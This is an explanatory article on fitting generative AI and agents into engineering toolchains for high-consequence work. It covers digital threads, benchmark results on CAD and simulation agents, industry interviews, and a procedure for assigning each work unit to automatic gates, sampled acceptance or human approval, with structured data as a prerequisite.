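# Integrating AI tools into engineering toolchains for high-consequence work

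## Engineering toolchains and the case for data and verification first

An engineering toolchain is the linked software and procedures used to take a product from requirements through design and analysis to manufacture. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, engineering firms have been trying to fit generative AI into their toolchains. They began with chatbots that answer questions about documents and have moved on to agents, which are AI systems that choose and run software tools over several steps to reach a goal. This is hardest in high-consequence work, where an undetected error can injure people, destroy costly equipment or cause a critical mission to fail. Because mechanical engineers' decisions end up in physical objects, *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* (Cunha, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) treats safety, reliability, traceability and accountability as non-negotiable,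 and a good average benchmark score does not guarantee any of them.

Many researchers and practitioners now think that progress in integrating AI into engineering toolchains depends less on better models than on machine-readable engineering data and on checking each AI output before anyone uses it.

### One bracket, from requirement to release

A bracket that holds a pump to an aircraft frame starts as a set of requirements: the load it must carry, the temperature range, the space available, the bolts it shares with neighbouring parts and a limit on mass. Engineers often keep these in a document, which is the first artefact. An artefact is any work product of engineering, such as a requirement, a model, a simulation input, a drawing or a report.

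A designer reads the document and builds the bracket's geometry in computer-aided design (CAD) software. A good CAD model is parametric, meaning it stores named dimensions and the relations between them, so that when someone widens the flange, the bolt holes move with it. But the designer typed those dimensions in. Unless someone has linked the thickness in the model to the load in the document, somebody has to remember to update the model when the load goes up.

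The next step is computer-aided engineering (CAE), which simulates how the part behaves. *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (2026) describes CAE as spanning fluid dynamics, finite element analysis and multiphysics modelling. For the bracket, an analyst would use finite element analysis, which divides the solid into small pieces and computes the stress in each. The analyst often works from an export file that contains the finished surfaces but not the dimensions and relations used to define them, and enters the material, loads and supports by hand from the same document the designer read. When a full simulation takes too long to repeat hundreds of times, a team may train a surrogate model, which is a fast, learned approximation of the simulation.

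A manufacturing engineer then uses computer-aided manufacturing (CAM) software to turn the geometry into instructions for a milling machine. Tolerances and surface finishes may exist only as marks on a drawing, which a person reads and keys in. Someone else enters the part number, revision and material into the product records. Inspectors measure the finished bracket against the drawing, and then an authorized person releases it.

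Release depends on a package of evidence. For the car industry, *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) lists what a supplier must provide: measured results for the numbered characteristics on the drawing, records of material and performance tests, authorised change documents and, where the customer requires it, approval from the customer's engineers. Incomplete coverage of the drawing is a common reason for rejection. Aircraft parts go through a different scheme that requires much the same evidence.

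At each hand-over in this chain, someone may retype information or leave it out. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Alam, Lentsch and colleagues, 2024), an MIT study based on interviews with industry experts, quotes a manufacturing expert at one of the ten largest carmakers on this sort of part. In the expert's example, one engineer manages the bracket and takes it through design reviews, while a separate designer makes the requested changes and hands the model back. "It's a little bit less linked than what most people expect," the expert said.

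Retyping causes obvious errors, but losing the design logic does subtler damage. *Engineering as Code* (2026) describes how the finished geometry shows where a hole is but not why it is there. Programs that check completed building models for collisions therefore flag pipes that the designer meant to pass through walls, because the model doesn't record that intent.

The remedy is what engineers call a digital thread, a set of linked records that lets them trace one part from requirement through design and production to test. It depends on structured data, in which fields, types, units, identifiers and links are explicit, so a program doesn't have to infer them. Arild Waaler, Martin Skjæveland and Dimitris Kyritsis of the University of Oslo write in their chapter of *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* (Lee, Su and colleagues, 2026) that the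 thread often breaks because technical information sits in separate documents across different tools and departments.

Suppose one of the bolt holes is two millimetres too close to the edge. If the designer notices while the bracket is still a model, they only need to change one dimension and rerun the simulation. After release, far more artefacts depend on the wrong dimension. Fixing it can require a change request, a new drawing revision, a repeated stress report, new machining instructions, a new inspection plan and a new approval package. Someone must also find the brackets already in stock or on aircraft in service.

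Alam and colleagues cite a 2008 conference paper for the claim that early design decisions determine 70% of a product's life-cycle cost. The figure is old, and it measures how much cost a firm commits early, not the penalty for a late fix. Still, there is little doubt that late fixes cost more than early ones.

### Verification, validation and tool qualification

Verification means checking that something meets its specification, while validation means checking that it suits its real use. An inspector who measures the bolt hole in the bracket and finds it within tolerance has verified it. If the bracket then cracks in service because nobody wrote down how the pump vibrates, the failure was in validation. Similarly, a team at the footwear company New Balance told Alam and colleagues that its products still break in use in ways that none of its mechanical tests predicted.

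The generator is the AI model that produces an artefact, and engineers treat it as untrusted until they have accepted the artefact. A verifier is a program that determines whether an artefact meets a written, checkable specification. The gate is the rule that either admits the artefact into the toolchain or sends the work to a fallback. The team declares the fallback in advance, and it is often a person doing the job the old way. These terms apply to one work unit at a time, meaning a piece of work small enough for a single rule of AI participation and acceptance to cover all of it. Choosing the diameter of the bracket's bolt holes could be one work unit, while designing the whole bracket is probably several.

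A verifier can only test requirements that somebody has formalised, meaning rewritten as conditions that a program can check. For example, "strong enough for a hard landing" becomes a load case, a material and a maximum stress. The verifier lacks soundness if it passes an artefact that breaks the conditions, and the formalisation lacks fidelity if the conditions do not capture what the requirement meant.

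In *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, Zou, Shen and colleagues (2026) found the fidelity problem when they gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, twelve written briefs for parts and mechanisms. The model met every listed requirement in all twelve. But it also left gaps where structures should join and left drive components without a connection to transmit their motion, flaws that the listed requirements did not cover.

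Tool qualification is a formal process for showing that a software tool can be relied on for a stated purpose in a regulated project. Each industry has its own standards for it. In aviation, broadly, a team must qualify a tool if it intends to rely on the tool's output without checking that output separately. A firm can therefore either show that the tool is dependable or check everything it produces. A generative model is a poor candidate for qualification because it may answer differently from one run to the next and its supplier may replace it within months, and this is much of the case for verifying its output instead.

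### The 2024 verdict from MIT

Alam and colleagues published their framework in March 2024, when the tools they considered were ChatGPT, Google's Bard and early versions of Claude. They had asked engineers, manufacturers, technology executives and entrepreneurs where generative AI might help. They concluded that the tools then available could not do what those people wanted, and identified five deficiencies.

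The models' output was unreliable because it departed from instructions, contradicted itself and included made-up information. If engineers had to check every answer, they would lose the productivity gain. The models had little domain knowledge because they were trained mostly on the public internet, while most of the useful manufacturing data was held inside companies. They also lacked knowledge of the standards that products must meet, such as those from ISO and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. They were hard to fit into existing workflows, where much of the software predates them. They also could not combine formats such as text, images and sensor readings in one task.

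The framework also sets six goals for the next generation of tools. Three concern people, which fits the work of two team members, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. Tools should widen a designer's range of ideas, pass on the know-how of an ageing workforce before it retires, and make workers more productive rather than automate for its own sake.

The other three bear directly on data and checking. Adherence to first principles means connecting the generator to the physics-based simulations engineers already use, so that proposed designs have to respect real constraints. A shared data ecosystem would pool design and production data across firms, perhaps starting with discontinued products. Two suggested ways to protect trade secrets are federated learning, in which firms train a common model without handing over their data, and differential privacy, which adds noise so that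 nobody can pick out a single record. Continuous assessment means benchmarks for each industry, written with help from its own experts, and ongoing monitoring of tools in use, done partly by skilled engineers.

The data goal looks the most fragile of the six. A manufacturing expert warned the researchers that companies guard even "the most uninteresting of parts". Interviews are good evidence of what practitioners want and fear, but they are a poor way to establish what a model can do, and the 2024 conclusions about model capability are now out of date.

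### What later models have fixed

Domain knowledge has improved most. Zou and colleagues showed GPT-6 Astra twelve CAD models from engineering practice, with a list of ten possible part classes, and it classified all twelve correctly. With neither the list nor web search, it mistook a quick-disconnect coupling for a check valve. In simulation, *CAE-Bench* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes 24 fixed problems in fluid dynamics and related physics. Six of the 15 models tested scored full marks on all 24, so benchmarks of this kind no longer separate the best models.

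The complaint about formats is also much weaker now. GPT-6 Astra worked from text, engineering drawings, rendered images and solid geometry in the same set of tests. But it does not always precisely reproduce what it reads. It produced valid solids from six of eight sets of drawings. Of the three cases with several parts, one fitted together, one had overlapping parts and one could not be assembled.

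How well AI tools handle standards depends on the form the rules take. In *MCERF*, Naghavi Khanghah, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested a system on 1,449 questions about the 140-page rulebook of Formula SAE, a student racing-car competition. An earlier system had split the rulebook's text into short chunks and retrieved the closest matches. Their system searches whole pages as images, which keeps tables and figures intact, and it raised average accuracy by 32.6% relative to the best earlier retrieval result. The comparison also includes a newer model, GPT-5-mini, so the change in retrieval may not account for all of the gain. The researchers want engineers to use the system as an aid, not an authority.

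The best model now satisfies design rules that already exist as a program. *PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 26 design tasks in photonics, the engineering of devices that steer light, and ran the open-ended designs through automatic manufacturing-rule checks. GPT-6 Astra received error diagnostics on 148 trial submissions during development, and its final designs were valid on all 16 open-ended tasks. But across all 11 combinations of model and agent software, about 40% of the final designs on those tasks were invalid.

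AI tools also now work better with existing software. Agents can run a simulation toolchain from end to end given a short description, and GPT-6 Astra produced native files, with construction history, for the commercial CAD package SOLIDWORKS. Speed is still a complaint. Zou and colleagues recorded mean times in the tens of minutes for several kinds of modelling task, and 3 hours 41 minutes for the slowest case, which is inconvenient for a designer who wants to try six variants in a morning.

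The remaining MIT complaint, the first on the list, is about reliability, and it still holds. Three of the 2026 tests let us compare outputs that were only well formed with outputs that did the job. The third test in the table, *CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026), used older models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are at least a generation behind the current ones, and allowed one attempt per task.

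| Test | Attempts | Well formed | Did the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding editable CAD models from bare geometry (Zou and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra) | 11 | 6 valid solids | 4 survived all ten prescribed edits |
| Open-ended photonic design (Momeni and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra) | 16 | 16 valid designs | 2 met the performance targets |
| Writing CAD programs from briefs (Singh and colleagues, eight older models) | 2,400 | 1,030 ran and gave a valid solid | 432 also met the stated requirements |

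The experiment in the first row tested whether a model could recover lost design logic like the bracket's. The researchers gave the model finished geometry, asked it to recover the sketches, features and relations behind it, and then changed one dimension at a time. When they increased the depth of one rebuilt housing, the holes that depended on that depth did not update, and the new material closed them up.

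Singh and colleagues give an example that would worry an analyst more. A generated program wrongly tied the base of a cone and a circle of bolt holes to the radius of a flange. The model rebuilt without reported errors at every setting, and the simulation ran every time. At the smallest radius, the computed stress was 3.43 megapascals, compared with 1.15 for the reference part.

Silent failure of this kind is also the most common kind of failure in the harder part of *CAE-Bench*, where the agent has to write a solver, a program that computes a physical result, for a whole class of problems. The agent sees a few public cases, whose example outputs are correctly formatted but contain random values. Zhou and colleagues then freeze the solver and run it on hidden cases with other shapes, materials or boundary conditions. A solver earns full marks on a case if its normalised error is 5% or less,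 and nothing if the error is 10% or more. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model in the test, averaged 42.48 out of 100 on the hidden cases. In most of the zero-score cases, the solver ran properly and returned a correctly formatted file, but the numbers in it were too inaccurate to use.

The CAD samples are small, and most of the photonics runs happened only once per task. The two successes in sixteen in photonics also don't show how the agents compare with people, because the benchmark's experts only had to show that a valid design existed for each open-ended task, not that a human engineer would meet the targets in the agents' time limit of about two hours. Still, the tests found the same weakness. Current models usually produce something that opens and runs, but somebody still has to check whether it is right.

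### Depth, breadth and where the limit lies

In another chapter of Lee and colleagues' roadmap, Faez Ahmed, Wei Chen and Mark Fuge ask why machines cannot yet design other machines. They sort the obstacles along two axes, design depth and design breadth. Depth is how well AI performs one specialised task, such as modelling geometry or approximating a simulation. Breadth is how well it combines data and knowledge across disciplines and over a product's whole life. On each axis they separate technical limits, where the methods do not yet work, from barriers to adoption, where the methods may work but organisations still cannot use them.

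The technical limits on how deeply AI can be integrated into engineering toolchains are generalisation, diagnosis and verification. Engineering data are sparse and proprietary, and a model trained on car aerodynamics is unlikely to transfer to drone wings. An engineer who doubts a fluid simulation can refine its mesh and see whether the answer stops changing, but has no equivalent check for a neural network whose training data are hidden. In most applications, a physics check alone may not show that a design meets the need. The barriers to deeper adoption are mostly about trust. Aviation regulators want an auditable chain of evidence, and it is unclear who should sign off on a design from a black-box model. Small changes to existing designs may be easier to certify, which gives firms a reason to avoid more radical uses of AI.

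The first technical limit on how broadly AI can be used is that requirements, CAD models, simulations, test logs and manufacturing documents sit in incompatible systems, so no model can learn from the whole engineering process. The barriers to adoption are the cost of connecting tools from different vendors, the fear that proprietary designs will leak, and AI products that don't fit the version control, reviews and certification milestones that engineers work by.

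On this map, nearly all the benchmark results above fall under technical depth. None of those benchmarks scores a part all the way from written requirement to inspected hardware, so there is much less evidence on breadth, and it comes largely from argument and interviews. It is also less independent than it may look, because Ahmed is an author of the 2024 framework, this chapter and *MCERF*.

Data and checking may now limit the use of AI in high-consequence engineering more than model ability does. The best experimental support among these sources comes from *Can It Actually Work?* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), in which agents were given 46 tasks designing mechanisms such as clamps, winches and alarm clocks. When GPT-6 Astra chose its own tests, 8 of its designs worked in simulation. The researchers then gave it a workflow that turned each request into physical tests suited to the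 mechanism, ran them and reported the failures in detail, and it solved 22. Grok 4.6, from xAI, went from 10 to 19. One reservation is that GPT-6 Astra also set up the final tests for every contestant, although a program decided the outcomes.

The evidence for the data half of the claim is weaker. Waaler and his co-authors argue that where structure is missing, AI models become unreliable and engineers can no longer validate their output. This is plausible, and the rulebook experiment lends it some support, but neither the argument nor the experiment isolates the effect of better data on a real engineering job.

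Some evidence counts against putting data and verification first, because it shows that model ability also limits these results. With the tests in place, GPT-6 Astra still failed on 24 of the 46 mechanisms, and the strongest model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, solved only five of the 15 most complex. In the photonics benchmark, the agents could consult an automatic evaluator as they worked. GPT-6 Astra did so about 25 times per task, but most of its designs still missed their targets.

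If the claim still holds despite this, it is because it concerns how a firm can use a model's outputs. A firm with a sound and faithful check can keep the 22 mechanisms that work and give the other 24 to its engineers. A firm without one has 46 plausible mechanisms and no cheap way to tell which work. A better model that got 40 right would leave it in nearly the same position, because in high-consequence work it could not release any of them based on an average success rate. But checking and the fallback both cost money. If most outputs fail, the firm pays to generate and reject them and then does the work by hand, so the model's ability is the limit again. The break-even success rate will differ from one work unit to the next.

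## Deciding which work to give to AI

Because the break-even point differs from one work unit to the next, a firm has to choose the work before it chooses the model. Chakraborty (2026) reported in *Octave advances AI workflows with engineering partners* that MAIRE and Fluor, two large engineering contractors, are developing AI tools for planning, for reviewing 3D models and for compliance checks on piping and instrumentation diagrams (the drawings that show how a plant's pipes, valves and sensors connect). In two of these three uses, AI checks a design instead of producing one. This is a cautious way to start, because if the AI misses a fault, the firm is no worse off than before, as long as its human reviewers stay as careful as they were.

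### Interviews at 28 companies

For *Agentic AI in Engineering and Manufacturing* (2026), Edwards, Bauer and colleagues at MIT asked people across the industry which tasks suit AI. They held 33 interviews, usually lasting 30 to 60 minutes, at 28 companies. Six were large organisations such as NASA and GE Vernova, 14 were small or medium-sized firms, five developed AI products, and three (Autodesk, PTC and Siemens) sold design software. The questions covered which tasks were repetitive, which single task people would hand to an agent, and whether engineers would trust its suggestions. The researchers then grouped recurring ideas into themes and prioritised those that came up in more than one of the four company groups.

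The researchers picked organisations already active in the field and asked interviewees to suggest others. This is a good way to find people with first-hand experience, but it cannot show how common a view is. Eight of the 28 companies sell AI or design software, so they have a commercial interest in the findings. The researchers did include sceptics and firms that had not adopted AI, but they collected opinions and did not measure hours saved or errors made.

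Some of the evidence is thin. Edwards and colleagues list among their main findings that some engineers spend 25% of their working hours on data-heavy tasks, but that figure comes from one NASA engineer's account of a sample project. The study is also not an independent check on MIT's 2024 framework, because John Hart and Faez Ahmed worked on both.

### Three kinds of suitable work

The interviewees were most willing to give AI repetitive, high-volume work with a clear structure. An engineering manager at a major defence contractor described requirements documents of 50 to 1,000 pages. Engineers compare the requirements in a matrix to work out how a mechanical choice affects the electrical design, the battery management and eventually the software. At a small electronics manufacturer, the repetitive work was typing component descriptions into the company's records and comparing old and new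 revisions of a design. Four of the five contract manufacturers in the study had already written their own scripts for jobs like these. Some had trouble maintaining them, in one case because "the person who created the software quit several years ago".

Data-intensive work has a clear goal, but there is too much information, or it is too scattered or slow to read. A NASA engineer said the agency's designs, test results and anomaly reports from decades of missions were hard to get at. Another example is electronics design review, in which someone compares a circuit with the data sheet of every component in it. AllSpice, one of the AI developers in the study, sells agents that make a first pass at this comparison.

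The remaining kind of work is coordination across several tools or departments. When a manufacturer asks a supplier for a quotation, the supplier configures the part, checks whether it can make the part, calculates the cost and replies. An agent could handle all of these steps.

Edwards and colleagues expect more value from using AI to coordinate work. Many firms repeat nearly the same process on every project, so an agent that captures the process once can run it again. The agent would also let firms try more designs. A NASA engineer said this is hard now because the designer's model has to be turned into one mesh for the structural simulation and another for the thermal specialist. "People have spent a week making a mesh", the engineer said, so they don't want anyone to change the design. A faster CAD tool would not help much, because the week is spent on work that comes after the CAD model.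 Cunha and colleagues also attribute the interest in agents to workflows that need a lot of human coordination.

This is a reasonable argument, but coordination has the weakest support of the three. Both examples that Edwards and colleagues give for it come from employees of AI developers, and one is about private equity and consulting firms. They also say that the infrastructure, data quality and verification that coordination needs are largely absent today.

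Giving AI repetitive work has better support, because its effect has been measured. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) is a case study of a smaller firm that programs industrial robots, which involves niche programming languages and a lot of looking at simulations. Over two focus days, an agent made the engineers more productive only on a task that required highly repetitive code. Results improved as the engineers learned to use the agent and adapted it to their field, and experience with AI mattered more than experience with robots. The trial was short and covered only one firm, but it suggests that a bad first week is weak evidence that a firm chose the wrong work.

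### Why AI stays advisory in safety-critical work

Most of the companies interviewed were not running fully autonomous agents. In safety-critical work, interviewees described AI as a source of suggestions. The director of structural dynamics at a large aerospace company uses it that way, and engineers there still apply their own judgement. A defence engineer said, "AI suggestions should be supplementary, not blindly trusted." Where firms use AI to help with validation, it screens for possible problems and an experienced engineer makes the final decision.

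Some interviewees doubted that the models were good enough. Others cared more about what happens after a failure. An engineer at a defence robotics company can currently replay the data from a malfunction and find the line of code that caused it, which is much harder with a neural network. Engineers also expect the same input to give the same output, and a generative model may give different ones. The consequences of a mistake vary greatly between tasks. A mistake in an aircraft bracket can be serious, but an engineer at Cyvl, a company that surveys roads, said that misjudging the severity of a pothole matters little because the crew will do much the same repair anyway.

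Interviewees disagreed about how long this will last. One NASA engineer thought that agents might eventually automate nearly all of development, while Edwards and colleagues regard human oversight as a permanent part of high-stakes work. Even when AI is formally "advisory," an engineer who accepts every suggestion without much thought has in practice delegated the decision.

The label "safety-critical" is also too coarse for deciding which work to give to AI, because it usually describes a whole product, and designing one involves many jobs that have little in common. For a bracket, these jobs include measuring whether a bolt hole is in the right place, which a program can do, and deciding whether the bracket should have been a different shape, which it cannot.

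### Sorting work one unit at a time

In *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), Puxue Tan, an engineer at Queen's University Belfast, gives a procedure that starts by splitting an activity into work units, so that each can be assigned separately. An engineering report, for example, splits into its numbers, which a program can compare with their sources, and its completeness and clarity, which an engineer has to judge.

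For each unit, the firm writes down the requirement and the inputs that the unit is allowed to assume, including their units of measurement, where they came from and whether they agree with earlier work. Any assurance about the output holds only for such inputs. The firm then goes through these questions in order and stops at the first one that settles the matter:

1. Does an established, validated tool already produce this output, and would AI add nothing worthwhile? If so, the firm keeps the tool.
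2. Can AI contribute anything useful here, and do the rules permit it? If not, the unit stays free of AI.
3. May an AI artefact become the output of the unit? If not, a person makes the decision and AI only advises.
4. Is there an approved formalisation, and a working verifier with evidence that it is sound? If so, an automatic gate decides which AI artefacts to admit.
5. If there is a formalisation but no such verifier, has the firm calibrated an acceptance rule on a sample of past cases? If so, it can use sampled acceptance. If not, a person has to approve each AI draft.

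The first question would rule out AI for some of the work that the MIT interviewees wanted to give it. At the defence contractor, engineers check every drawing and dimension before release. Edwards and colleagues call this ripe for automation because the rules are well defined. But if they are, an ordinary program can apply them the same way every time. The firm may need AI only to read drawings that exist as images.

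Tan's procedure includes a check on whether AI adds enough value, but only for work that an established tool already does. For work that people do now, Tan asks whether AI can contribute and whether the firm permits it. The firm should also ask whether AI's contribution is worth the effort of checking it.

Questions 4 and 5 are about what exists today. If a team could write a verifier but hasn't, the unit goes to human approval and the team records the automatic gate as a target. When Tan applied the procedure to the records of an earlier wing-spar analysis, none of the 22 items qualified for an automatic gate or sampled acceptance. Checks recorded as formal or statistical verification were actually human judgements that nobody had written down.

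Each arrangement has conditions the firm must meet before using it. Human approval, for instance, needs a named person with the authority to approve. Until the firm has evidence for every condition, the unit carries on under its existing process without AI. Tan sorts this evidence into four kinds: mathematical proof, data, a recorded decision by someone with authority, and engineering evidence such as tests and reviews. The firm has to revisit the answers when a requirement changes, somebody finishes a verifier or a new model can do something the old one couldn't.

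### Six arrangements that do not form a scale

The procedure can end in six ways, and each lets the firm claim something different about the output.

| Arrangement | What AI does | What the firm can claim | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic gate | Produces the output | Every admitted artefact meets the formalisation, if the verifier is sound | Whether the formalisation captures the requirement |
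| Sampled acceptance | Produces the output | The error rate among accepted outputs is below a stated limit, with stated confidence | Whether any particular output is right |
| Human approval of an AI draft | Writes a draft | A named, authorised person accepted it | Whether that person was right |
| Human decision with AI advice | Advises | A named, authorised person made the decision and can identify the AI material | Whether the advice helped or misled |
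| Retained tool | Nothing | The established tool produced the output, within its valid range | Whether the engineering model suits the problem |
| No AI | Nothing | No AI artefact went into the output | Whether the output is right |

Sampled acceptance suits work where the only trustworthy check is slow or expensive, such as expert review. The firm scores each AI output with faster, cheaper checks, such as automatic tests or agreement between models, and accepts those that score above a threshold. It sets the threshold by having experts judge a sample. Agreement between models is not enough by itself, because different models often make the same mistakes.

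The sample has to be large. Suppose the firm fixes its acceptance rule in advance, and the experts find no errors among the outputs that the rule accepts. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of *k* correct outputs in a row would be 0.99^*k*, which falls below 5% at *k* = 299. The firm therefore needs 299 accepted outputs without an error to be 95% confident that the rate is at most 1%, and 2,995 to be as confident that it is at most 0.1%. If the rule accepts only 60% of outputs, the experts have to judge about 500 to get 299 accepted ones. The result applies to one version of the model, so the firm has to calibrate again after a significant update.

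Tan argues that the claims in the table's third column are of different kinds, so the rows do not form a scale of falling trust in AI from top to bottom. An automatic gate supports a claim about each artefact, sampled acceptance supports one about a population, and human approval supports one about who took responsibility. These claims have no common unit of comparison. For example, a gate that checks only the bolt holes is neither safer nor less safe than an engineer's approval of the whole drawing.

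Tan allows one comparison between a sound gate and a sampled rule. If both use the same formalisation, the gate is at least as good on errors, because nothing it admits can violate the formalisation. However, the gate may reject far more usable work than the rule.

*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, takes the opposite approach and places every task on one scale of AI autonomy, from Tier 1 to Tier 4. Managers rate how structured the task is, how easily someone can verify the output, how serious an error would be and how well the AI has done on this type of task. A matrix converts these ratings into a tier. Tasks where an error would be serious never rise above Tier 2, even if they are highly structured and easy to verify and the AI has a long record of success. If the AI has no record on such a task, the matrix marks it as "AI-restricted".

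The two approaches disagree most about that record. *HAIF* requires a model to earn promotion from the lower tiers on each type of task. In Tan's scheme, the generator's reliability does not affect the claim an automatic gate supports, because a poor generator just has more of its output rejected. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) agrees with Tan on this point, since it allows delegation without trust where outputs are highly verifiable, as with mathematical proofs.

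This seems right for a mathematical proof. For a mechanical part, the formalisation usually leaves something out, as the design briefs given to GPT-6 Astra did, so the generator's tendencies matter again. A generator that often leaves gaps between structures that should join will get more bad parts through the same gate than one that rarely does. A track record is therefore useful evidence about faults the gate cannot detect, and a firm needs that evidence more when the gate checks less.

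### A bracket redesign in six units

Suppose a supplier replaces the pump on the aircraft bracket with a heavier model, and the team has to redesign the bracket. Another firm could reasonably split the work differently.

The team first needs a list of what has changed. The supplier sends a new interface document as a PDF, and AI compares it with the old one and drafts a list of changes to the loads, bolt pattern and temperature range. No program can confirm that the list is complete, so an engineer reads both documents and approves or corrects the AI draft. If the supplier sent structured data, an ordinary comparison program could find the changes, and this step would no longer need AI.

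Next, someone has to choose how the bracket will carry the extra load. It could have a thicker flange, another rib or a stronger alloy. Competent engineers might disagree, and the choice affects cost, mass and the neighbouring parts. The firm treats this as a human decision with AI advice, so AI can set out the options with rough estimates for each but does not choose between them.

The third unit is the CAD model of the chosen design. No existing tool produces it automatically, and the firm is willing to use a model written by AI if it passes a check. The team has approved a list of conditions covering the position of the bolt holes, their distance from the edge, the wall thickness and the space available, and has tested a program that measures them. To catch lost design logic, the program also changes each main dimension in turn and checks that the holes move accordingly. The program serves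 as the automatic gate for this unit. If several attempts fail, a designer builds the model by hand and puts it through the same gate.

Before running a simulation, an analyst has to decide which loads to apply, how to model the aircraft frame's support of the bracket and how fine the mesh should be. AI can suggest a set-up and point out loads the analyst may have forgotten, but the analyst makes these decisions because they require judging whether a simplified model represents the real bracket.

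The firm keeps its validated finite element solver for running the simulation, because asking a language model to estimate the stresses would only add a source of error. A short script compares the highest stress with the limit. The set-up is a separate unit because the solver can work correctly even if the analyst chose the wrong supports.

Finally, a mechanic bolts the first bracket and the new pump to a frame and records whether they fit. This unit of work doesn't use AI because AI has nothing to contribute to it.

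Under this split, nobody has to check whether a mechanic can get a wrench onto the bolts. The gate measures the holes but not the space around them, and the analyst is thinking about stress. If there is too little room, the mechanic will find out at the trial fit, after the firm has paid to machine the part. To prevent such gaps, Tan requires evidence that the units together cover the whole requirement, and warns that narrowing a reviewer's job can leave part of it unchecked. Here the team could add a clearance test to the gate, or have a designer approve the access before anyone orders the part.

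None of the six units uses sampled acceptance. A single redesign is not a recurring population. Even a firm that redesigned 50 brackets a year would need about six years to collect 299 accepted models, and it would have changed its AI model many times by then. Tan suggests that a better candidate would be AI summaries of standard inspection records that recur across many parts.

The bracket is also fairly typical in having only one automatic gate. In Tan's own trial, on a wing spar, one of the 17 units had an automatic gate, six kept established tools, and the other ten depended on a person's approval or decision.

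### Would it be simpler to review everything?

Many firms would prefer the simpler rule that a person reviews everything AI produces. This rule needs no formalisation or classification, and it does not change who is responsible. An attentive reviewer can also notice faults nobody thought to list, such as the missing wrench clearance.

Tan's main objection to this is that a rule requiring someone to review everything is not evidence of what the reviewer checked or against which specification. Reviewers are also fallible. Tan cites a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which found that both experts and novices rely too much on automated aids, and that training alone does not prevent it. Blanket review also does not address whether AI should be doing the job at all. A firm could have a language model estimate stresses and an engineer check every estimate, even though it already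 had a solver that could calculate them.

It is harder to show that a gate does better than the people who do the work now. For work that recurs, Tan derives a condition. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the gate admits the AI artefact. Let *h* be the rate at which the existing process would have got those same cases wrong. Among the admitted artefacts, let *e* be the share that break the formalisation and *f* the share that meet the formalisation but miss the real requirement. The share of correct outputs then rises by at least

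*a* × (*h* − *e* − *f*).

This assumes that the fallback handles rejected cases as well as the existing process would have. With a sound verifier, *e* is zero. Suppose the gate admits 60% of bracket models, designers working by hand would have got 3% of those wrong, and 1% of the admitted models have a fault that the gate cannot detect. The firm gains 0.6 × (0.03 − 0.01), or 1.2 more correct models per hundred. If undetectable faults affect 4% instead, it loses 0.6 per hundred, even though every admitted model meets the standard that the gate checks.

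A firm can easily get *h* wrong. If a gate mostly admits simple brackets, on which designers rarely make mistakes, a firm that uses its overall error rate for *h* will overestimate the benefit. The value of *f* may be impossible to measure exactly, but the formula at least shows what a firm would need to know. Tan offers no equivalent for human approval, because nothing in that arrangement limits how often the approver is wrong. Someone who has seen a bad AI draft may also do the job worse than someone who started fresh.

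The classification takes extra effort, because someone has to split the work, write the formalisations, build the verifiers and keep the records up to date. Many of the answers are judgements, so two teams may sort the same job differently. Tan has applied the procedure to only one engineering project, made the engineering judgements alone and had no manual process to compare it with, so there is no evidence yet that it saves time or prevents errors.

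It also covers little of the coordination work that Edwards and colleagues consider most valuable. An agent that coordinates a quotation or a redesign passes the output of one unit to the next, but Tan's assurances apply only within a unit. If the analyst enters the old pump's weight, the gate and the solver can both work correctly and the bracket will still be too weak. Tan leaves combining assurances across a workflow to future research, so a firm that automates coordination has to check the hand-overs as well as the units.

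A firm does not have to choose between the two rules at the outset. Tan's procedure already falls back on human approval when AI may produce the output and nothing better is available, so a firm can start with human approval and move units to automatic gates as it builds them. It should still ask the first two questions straight away, because they take little effort and may show that a job doesn't need AI. Verifiers are expensive, so they are most worth building where the same check will run many times. A program that measures bolt holes and edge distances can check every bracket the firm makes, but one written for a single unusual casting may cost more than having a designer check the part.

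## Preparing engineering data

A program that checks measurements of the bolt holes in a bracket needs the bracket's identity, the specified hole positions and their tolerances. An engineer can piece this information together from a drawing, a few emails and memory, but somebody has to enter it into data fields before a program can use it.

Parts, holes, requirements and tests all need identifiers that stay the same when someone renames a file or moves a dimension. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes a temperature sensor on a soldering line that process engineers call TT-4201, the controller's program addresses as %IW64, and the production records list as ReflowZone4. An AI agent with no table matching these names will treat them as three sensors, and can give a fluent but wrong answer about whether the station is within its limits.

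Values need units, because a load of 400 could be in newtons or pounds-force. They also need versions, since a stress result for revision B of a bracket is not evidence about revision C. Provenance, a note of where each value came from, lets an engineer tell a measured strength from one copied out of a catalogue. Links must connect each requirement to the geometry, material, manufacturing process and test result. Without these links, a firm can keep all its documents in good order and still not know which stress report becomes obsolete when it switches to a heavier pump.

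### One tolerance in a scan and in a record

On the bracket drawing, for example, the designer puts a small box beside the four bolt holes. It contains a position symbol, the value ⌀0.2 and the letters A, B and C. An inspector reads this to mean that the axis of each hole must lie inside an imaginary cylinder 0.2 mm across, centred on the hole's exact intended position. The inspector measures that position from three reference features, called datums A, B and C.

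A scanned drawing stores a tolerance box as a patch of dark pixels. Text recognition may turn it into "0.2 A B C", which a program can search for or compare with the text on an older drawing. But the text doesn't show which holes the tolerance applies to, and the recognition software may have read the diameter sign as a zero.

The same tolerance as a structured record might look like this:

| Field | Value |
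|---|---|
| Identifier | TOL-117 |
| Applies to | Holes H1 to H4 in the CAD model of bracket BR-20, revision C |
| Type | Position, cylindrical zone |
| Size and unit | 0.2 mm |
| Datums, in order | A (mounting face), B (long edge), C (short edge) |
| Requirement | REQ-31: the pump bolts to the frame without rework |
| Material and process | Aluminium plate; drilling, operation 40 |
| Test result | Inspection report IR-882 |
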